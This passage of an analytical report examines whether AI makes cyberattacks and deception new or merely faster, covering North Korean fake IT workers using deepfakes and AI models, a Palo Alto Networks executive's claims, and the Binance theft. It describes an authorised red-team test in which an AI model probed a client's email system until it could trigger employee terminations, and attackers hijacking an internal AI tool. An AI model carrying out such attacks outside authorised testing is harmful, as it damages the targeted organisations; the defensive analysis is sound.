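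A Polish AI company interviewed two deepfaked candidates and suspected that one person was behind both, partly because the second seemed much more confident answering the same questions. Unit 42 found that the technical traces matched known North Korean methods. In February 2026 Gordenker said that a trained eye could still spot these deepfakes, but probably not for long. Advice about waving a hand in front of the face may therefore soon be outdated.

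### When AI does the job

A fake applicant may need a deepfake only for the interview, but one who can't do the job has to keep deceiving the employer every day after being hired. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that North Korean operators were using Anthropic's models to keep up this deception. Some couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without the models, yet they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs.

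Anthropic can see what people ask its models to do, which Unit 42 cannot, so its findings are better evidence of AI use than a fluent email or a suspicious video. They don't show how many of the workers are this dependent on AI, because Anthropic sees only its own users.

Anthropic also concluded that AI had "eliminated" the limit that years of specialised training used to place on the scheme, which probably goes too far for the scheme as a whole. Gordenker described a system that still selects children who are good at mathematics and trains them in English and computer science, and the governments behind the July 2026 alert wrote that the workers often have high-level IT skills. Some of Unit 42's clients were sorry to lose a good developer. AI seems to have let less capable people join a workforce that already had many skilled workers.

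### Checking who the worker is

In the IC3 alert, the governments mention AI as one way workers hide their identities, but none of the seven methods they then describe involves it. Those methods mostly involve borrowed documents, stand-ins, laptop farms and other people's bank accounts. Among the warning signs, the governments wrote that awkward machine translation can give an applicant away, but that language models can now produce convincing profiles. This partly supports Whitmore's remark, in the Palo Alto Networks article adapted from her April 2025 podcast appearance, that language barriers "have been virtually eliminated".

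Other warning signs are harder to hide with AI. The same identity document may appear on several accounts, or the name on the bank account may not match the applicant's. Different people may seem to answer at different times of day.

Gordenker considers identity verification the best way to catch these applicants, and would make every job offer conditional on it. The workers buy forged cards, so showing one to a webcam isn't enough. Unit 42 recommends software that checks the document for tampering, and a live check in which candidates hold up the physical card and perform actions on request. The employer also has to confirm that the person on the card is the one interviewed. Face-swapping threatens the live check, as it does at a bank, and the governments suggest interviewing in person.

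An accomplice with a genuine passport can still pass all of these checks and then let someone else do the work, so employers also need checks after hiring. Unit 42 suggests logins that require a physical device, although an accomplice who keeps the laptop could keep the device too. Gordenker recommends searching company computers for remote-access tools, since a worker in China can't use a laptop in Texas without remote control. Software searches can miss remote-access hardware, which plugs into the laptop's ports and behaves like an ordinary keyboard and screen.

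## Her 2026 assessment that AI makes attacks faster but not new

By late 2026 Whitmore was arguing that AI had made attacks faster and more numerous, but not new. Most of the available evidence supports her view of the techniques. Her assessment is less reassuring than she makes it sound, though, because when an old attack becomes cheap enough, attackers use it on people they used to ignore. The defences she recommends also work better against break-ins than against deception.

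### The November interview

In *Palo Alto Networks*, an article that appeared on 5 November, Jackson (2026) interviewed Whitmore for IT Brief New Zealand. "We're not seeing revolutionary types of attacks," she said, but she did see "a much faster speed and a greater scale."

She was talking mainly about software flaws, which frontier AI (the most capable models available) has become very good at finding. Palo Alto Networks had predicted in April that a flood of AI-discovered flaws would arrive within three to six months, and she said that time had come. The company had itself found 14,000 flaws in open-source software, then worked with the community to patch them. She doesn't discuss phishing or deepfakes in the published interview, so applying her conclusion to them is an inference.

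She also said investigators were now seeing criminals, often less skilled people working alone, who steal everything within reach and don't encrypt the victim's systems. They may ask for $50,000 or $100,000 for data that could have brought them tens of millions. Jackson attributes to her the view that AI could make anyone a hacker, but in her quoted remarks she doesn't link these thieves to AI.

Whitmore took comfort that the industry "has already built solutions for these challenges", such as controls on outbound traffic. Unit 42 had published similar findings in August, when McBroom (2026) reported in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* that existing tools, which watch how programs behave, stop AI-written code before it runs. But that same week other colleagues sounded much more worried. In *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, Kapko (2026) quotes Sam Rubin calling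 AI "a generational shift in cybersecurity" and saying that companies' defences weren't necessarily built for "machine-speed attacks".

Both views can be right if the tools work but companies respond too slowly. Whitmore had made a similar point in July in Cyber Magazine (2026), calling time "the dominant risk variable" and saying the shift "isn't about new controls".

Her assessment is also compatible with her calling AI "game-changing" in 2023, since she was talking about its impact, and an old technique can have a much bigger impact if criminals use it more often. Her December 2023 claim that attackers were generating "new types of malware" is harder to reconcile with the 2026 assessment, unless she meant new variants of familiar types.

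### Does it hold for deception?

Whitmore's other statements for 2026 deal more directly with deception. Palo Alto Networks' *6 Predictions for the AI Economy*, which carries her name, starts with "The New Age of Deception" and predicts that identity will be the year's "primary battleground". In March she told an interviewer that compromised identity was the biggest risk to victims, according to Schwab Network's *Fighting AI with AI* (2026). But identity includes stolen passwords as well as cloned voices, so it is unclear from these remarks how much of the problem she attributes to deepfakes.

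A Unit 42 colleague of hers described a more useful case in *Frontier AI Threats* (2026), a Palo Alto Networks talk posted in June. The presenter said that the criminal group ShinyHunters had used an AI voice deepfake to fool a company's help desk. The attackers were downloading thousands of records within 40 seconds of getting an account with access to the company's Salesforce data. The presenter didn't explain how investigators knew the voice was synthetic.

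If this description of the attack is accurate, it fits "not new" well, since Muddled Libra had already used human callers to deceive help desks. It is weaker evidence that AI makes attacks faster. The 40 seconds began after the deception had worked, and the download was fast because the account gave software direct access to the data. An attacker who was persuasive on the phone without AI could have downloaded the records just as quickly.

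A test described in the same talk shows more clearly how AI can speed up an old method. Shai Nahari's team, which attacks clients' systems with their permission, had found an email address connected to a client's internal system. The team set Mythos, an Anthropic model the company had early access to, to work on it. Mythos sent an empty email, learned from the error message that the subject line needed an action, and kept adjusting its emails until the system asked for a valid employee ID. It then found a list of employees on the dark web. After 15 minutes, it could make the system disable an employee's accounts and start the termination process. Nahari called this "the same process a human would use, just minus the human".

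Evidence from outside the company also supports her assessment. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) covers research released around August's Black Hat security conference and reports that AI was adding speed and scale without replacing the methods defenders already face. The July 2026 government alert on North Korean IT workers supports this for deception too, since the methods it described don't depend on AI. According to Anthropic's 2025 report on such workers, however, AI did more than make them faster, because some could not have done their jobs without it.

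### Nine million attacks "never previously seen"

In May 2025 Whitmore told the House Committee on Homeland Security in written testimony that her company blocked up to 31 billion attacks a day, of which up to nine million represented "novel attack methods never previously seen". She repeated the nine million figure at the hearing. Nobody invents attack methods at that rate, which is more than 100 every second, so the figure contradicts her 2026 assessment less than it seems to.

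The number probably came from a daily count the company publishes. Twelve days after the hearing, Palo Alto Networks' *It's time to fight AI with AI* listed 4.99 million "New Unique Attack Objects Identified". On 8 April the company's figure had been 3.54 million. Since the count varies this much, nine million could be its highest daily value, which would explain why she said "up to". The company doesn't define "object" there, but the word suggests individual items such as files.

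A new sample is a file or message that nobody has recorded before, while a new technique is a different way of attacking. If a criminal changes one character in a malicious program, the file's digital fingerprint changes, and a scanner that compares fingerprints will treat it as new, even though the program can still do what it did before. A chatbot can write a different fake-invoice email to each of 10,000 accountants, which makes 10,000 new samples of a technique that is older than email.

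Palo Alto Networks had blurred this distinction before. In 2024, its *New AI Access Security, AI-SPM and AI Runtime Security solutions* reported an average of 2.3 million "new and unique threats" a day. Its *fighting fire with fire* described these as 2.3 to 2.5 million "zero-day attacks", a term that normally means attacks on flaws the software's maker hasn't yet had a chance to fix.

If Whitmore's nine million were samples, the figure is compatible with her later view, since there could be many more variants but few or no new methods. Elsewhere in the same testimony she described the threat more carefully, warning that AI could make customised malware cheaper and cause a surge in "malware variants". Other witnesses at the hearing also stressed old weaknesses. Jeanette Manfra of Google Cloud told the House Committee on Homeland Security that attackers were still exploiting "very easily-known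 vulnerabilities". Jack Cable, who had worked at the US cyber defence agency CISA, said that most attacks exploit preventable flaws or insecure default settings. Whitmore's 2026 assessment is closer to their account than her nine million figure was.

### When an old attack gets cheap

The main problem with Whitmore's view is that cost and skill can matter more than novelty. For example, a fraud that earns $50,000 once in every 200 attempts would earn $250 per attempt on average. If each attempt takes a skilled person two days, the fraudster will probably look for richer targets. If AI cuts the cost to $5 per attempt, the same technique becomes worth trying on almost any business, and people without the skill can use it too.

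Whitmore's own remarks support this. In the November interview she said frontier AI "removes any obscurity that exists going forward", referring to old systems that attackers used to ignore because breaking into them took too much effort. The same should apply to deception. A small company that does business in Estonian had some protection because few foreign fraudsters could write the language well, and fewer would research its staff. AI can now write the messages, and in the 2024 trial by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues it also researched the targets.

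These newly attractive targets are also the least likely to have the defences she finds reassuring. Few small businesses have dedicated security staff, and the owner of a neglected server may not know it is still running. Whitmore advises smaller firms to monitor what enters and leaves the network, use multi-factor authentication and separate their systems. This is sensible advice, but a firm that has never needed to worry about attackers may not follow it in time.

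It's unclear how far AI has lowered the skill that attackers need. Anthropic's findings on North Korean workers suggest that AI can replace missing skill, while Hughes, Collier and Thomas found that beginners on criminal forums got little from it. If attacks now took less skill, one would expect to see the bulk thieves Whitmore described. But unskilled criminals were stealing data long before AI, and she gave no figures showing that their number had grown.

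### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The next day Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported a commentator's warning that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking. The findings Binance published four days later mostly describe older methods.

According to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, the attack began in June, when an employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the relevant credentials, but by then the hackers knew who worked on the team that handled the exchange's wallets.

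In September someone posing as a project director contacted another engineer through a real job-hunting site. The engineer interviewed for a job at a company that didn't exist, then downloaded an "assignment" containing malicious code. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later they took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports. Withdrawals of other currencies continued for nearly four hours. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea disputes this.

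Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the only new element was the victim's own AI tool. "None of it required a model," he said of the other steps, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, emphasised how AI helps attackers, saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). That remark is about hacking in general, not anything specific the thieves did with AI.

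AI may have helped with one part of the deception. The fake recruiters shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos, which Binance called more advanced than earlier social engineering. Landymore suggests that AI might have produced the images, but Binance's findings neither confirm nor rule that out. Accounts of the follow-up interview also differ. Landymore writes that it took place over text, which would have needed no deepfake, while The Korea Times describes a virtual meeting with the supposed chief executive.

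The theft therefore supports Whitmore's view that the techniques are not new, but it is poor evidence that AI makes attacks faster. The first transfers took only minutes, but the thieves had spent months preparing and kept withdrawing funds for nearly four hours. They were also unlike the careless attackers she described in November. She told Jackson that attackers who meet "any kind of hardening" move on to another organisation. That may be true of most attackers, but after Binance caught the first intrusion in June, these ones came back through a different employee.

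The hijacked AI tool is the best candidate for something new, but it is unclear whether the technique was new because how the attackers used the tool isn't in the published accounts. Whitmore's approach is to control AI agents' access much as a company would control a person's. If the Binance tool simply had too much access, the mistake was a familiar one, even though it involved a new kind of software.

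### Her advice, applied to deception

Whitmore told Jackson that companies should use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do, harden and isolate whatever they can't patch quickly, and cut the time they take to detect and respond to an attack to "single-digit minutes".

The first step does little against deception, because a software patch won't stop an employee from believing a caller. The second is more useful because it includes dividing up the network and granting access only when someone needs it, which limits what an attacker can gain by fooling one employee. Segal's main advice after the Binance theft was also a form of isolation: to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, instead of a work laptop.

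Responding faster limits the damage after a deception succeeds. In her May 2025 testimony, Whitmore said that about 60% of customers using her company's AI-powered security operations were resolving incidents in under 10 minutes. That would be fast enough to interrupt many thefts, but the ShinyHunters attackers were already downloading records after 40 seconds.

None of the three steps does much about payment fraud in which the criminal only imitates a colleague and never enters the network. An accounts clerk who believes the message makes an authorised payment from an authorised computer. For this kind of fraud, calling the supposed sender on a known number is more useful than anything on Whitmore's list. Segal adds another cheap measure, promising employees that they won't be punished for reporting a suspicious job interview. Without that promise, someone who has run a fake recruiter's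 code may stay quiet, because reporting it means admitting to job hunting.

### What her employer sells

Whitmore's third step closely matches her company's sales message. In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, told companies to spend their money on "detection and remediation", according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks CEO says AI demands a new focus* (2025). In a 2026 blog post, the company warned that "the window to prepare for this shift is closing" and directed readers to its products.

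The company can use almost any account of the threat to sell something. Rubin's warning in August that defences were too slow gives customers a reason to buy faster ones, and Whitmore's reassurance in November that solutions already exist gives them a reason to buy those. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *$375 billion CEO vouches for AI* that by December Arora was saying that defenders were winning. None of this makes any of them wrong, but it is a good reason to look for outside evidence before accepting their remedies.

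In judging whether attackers' techniques are new, Whitmore's access to cases matters more than her commercial interest, because a team that handles hundreds of breaches a year is well placed to notice a new method unless the method escapes detection altogether. Saying that attackers have invented nothing fundamentally new is also a less obvious sales pitch than saying they have.

Investigators may also be getting better at recognising AI in victims' records. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers' AI agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) reports a Unit 42 investigation of an attacker who used autonomous AI agents. This may be the 10-hour attack that Rubin had described in August. Such evidence is harder to get for deception, since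 a phone call in a cloned voice may leave nothing to examine unless someone recorded it.
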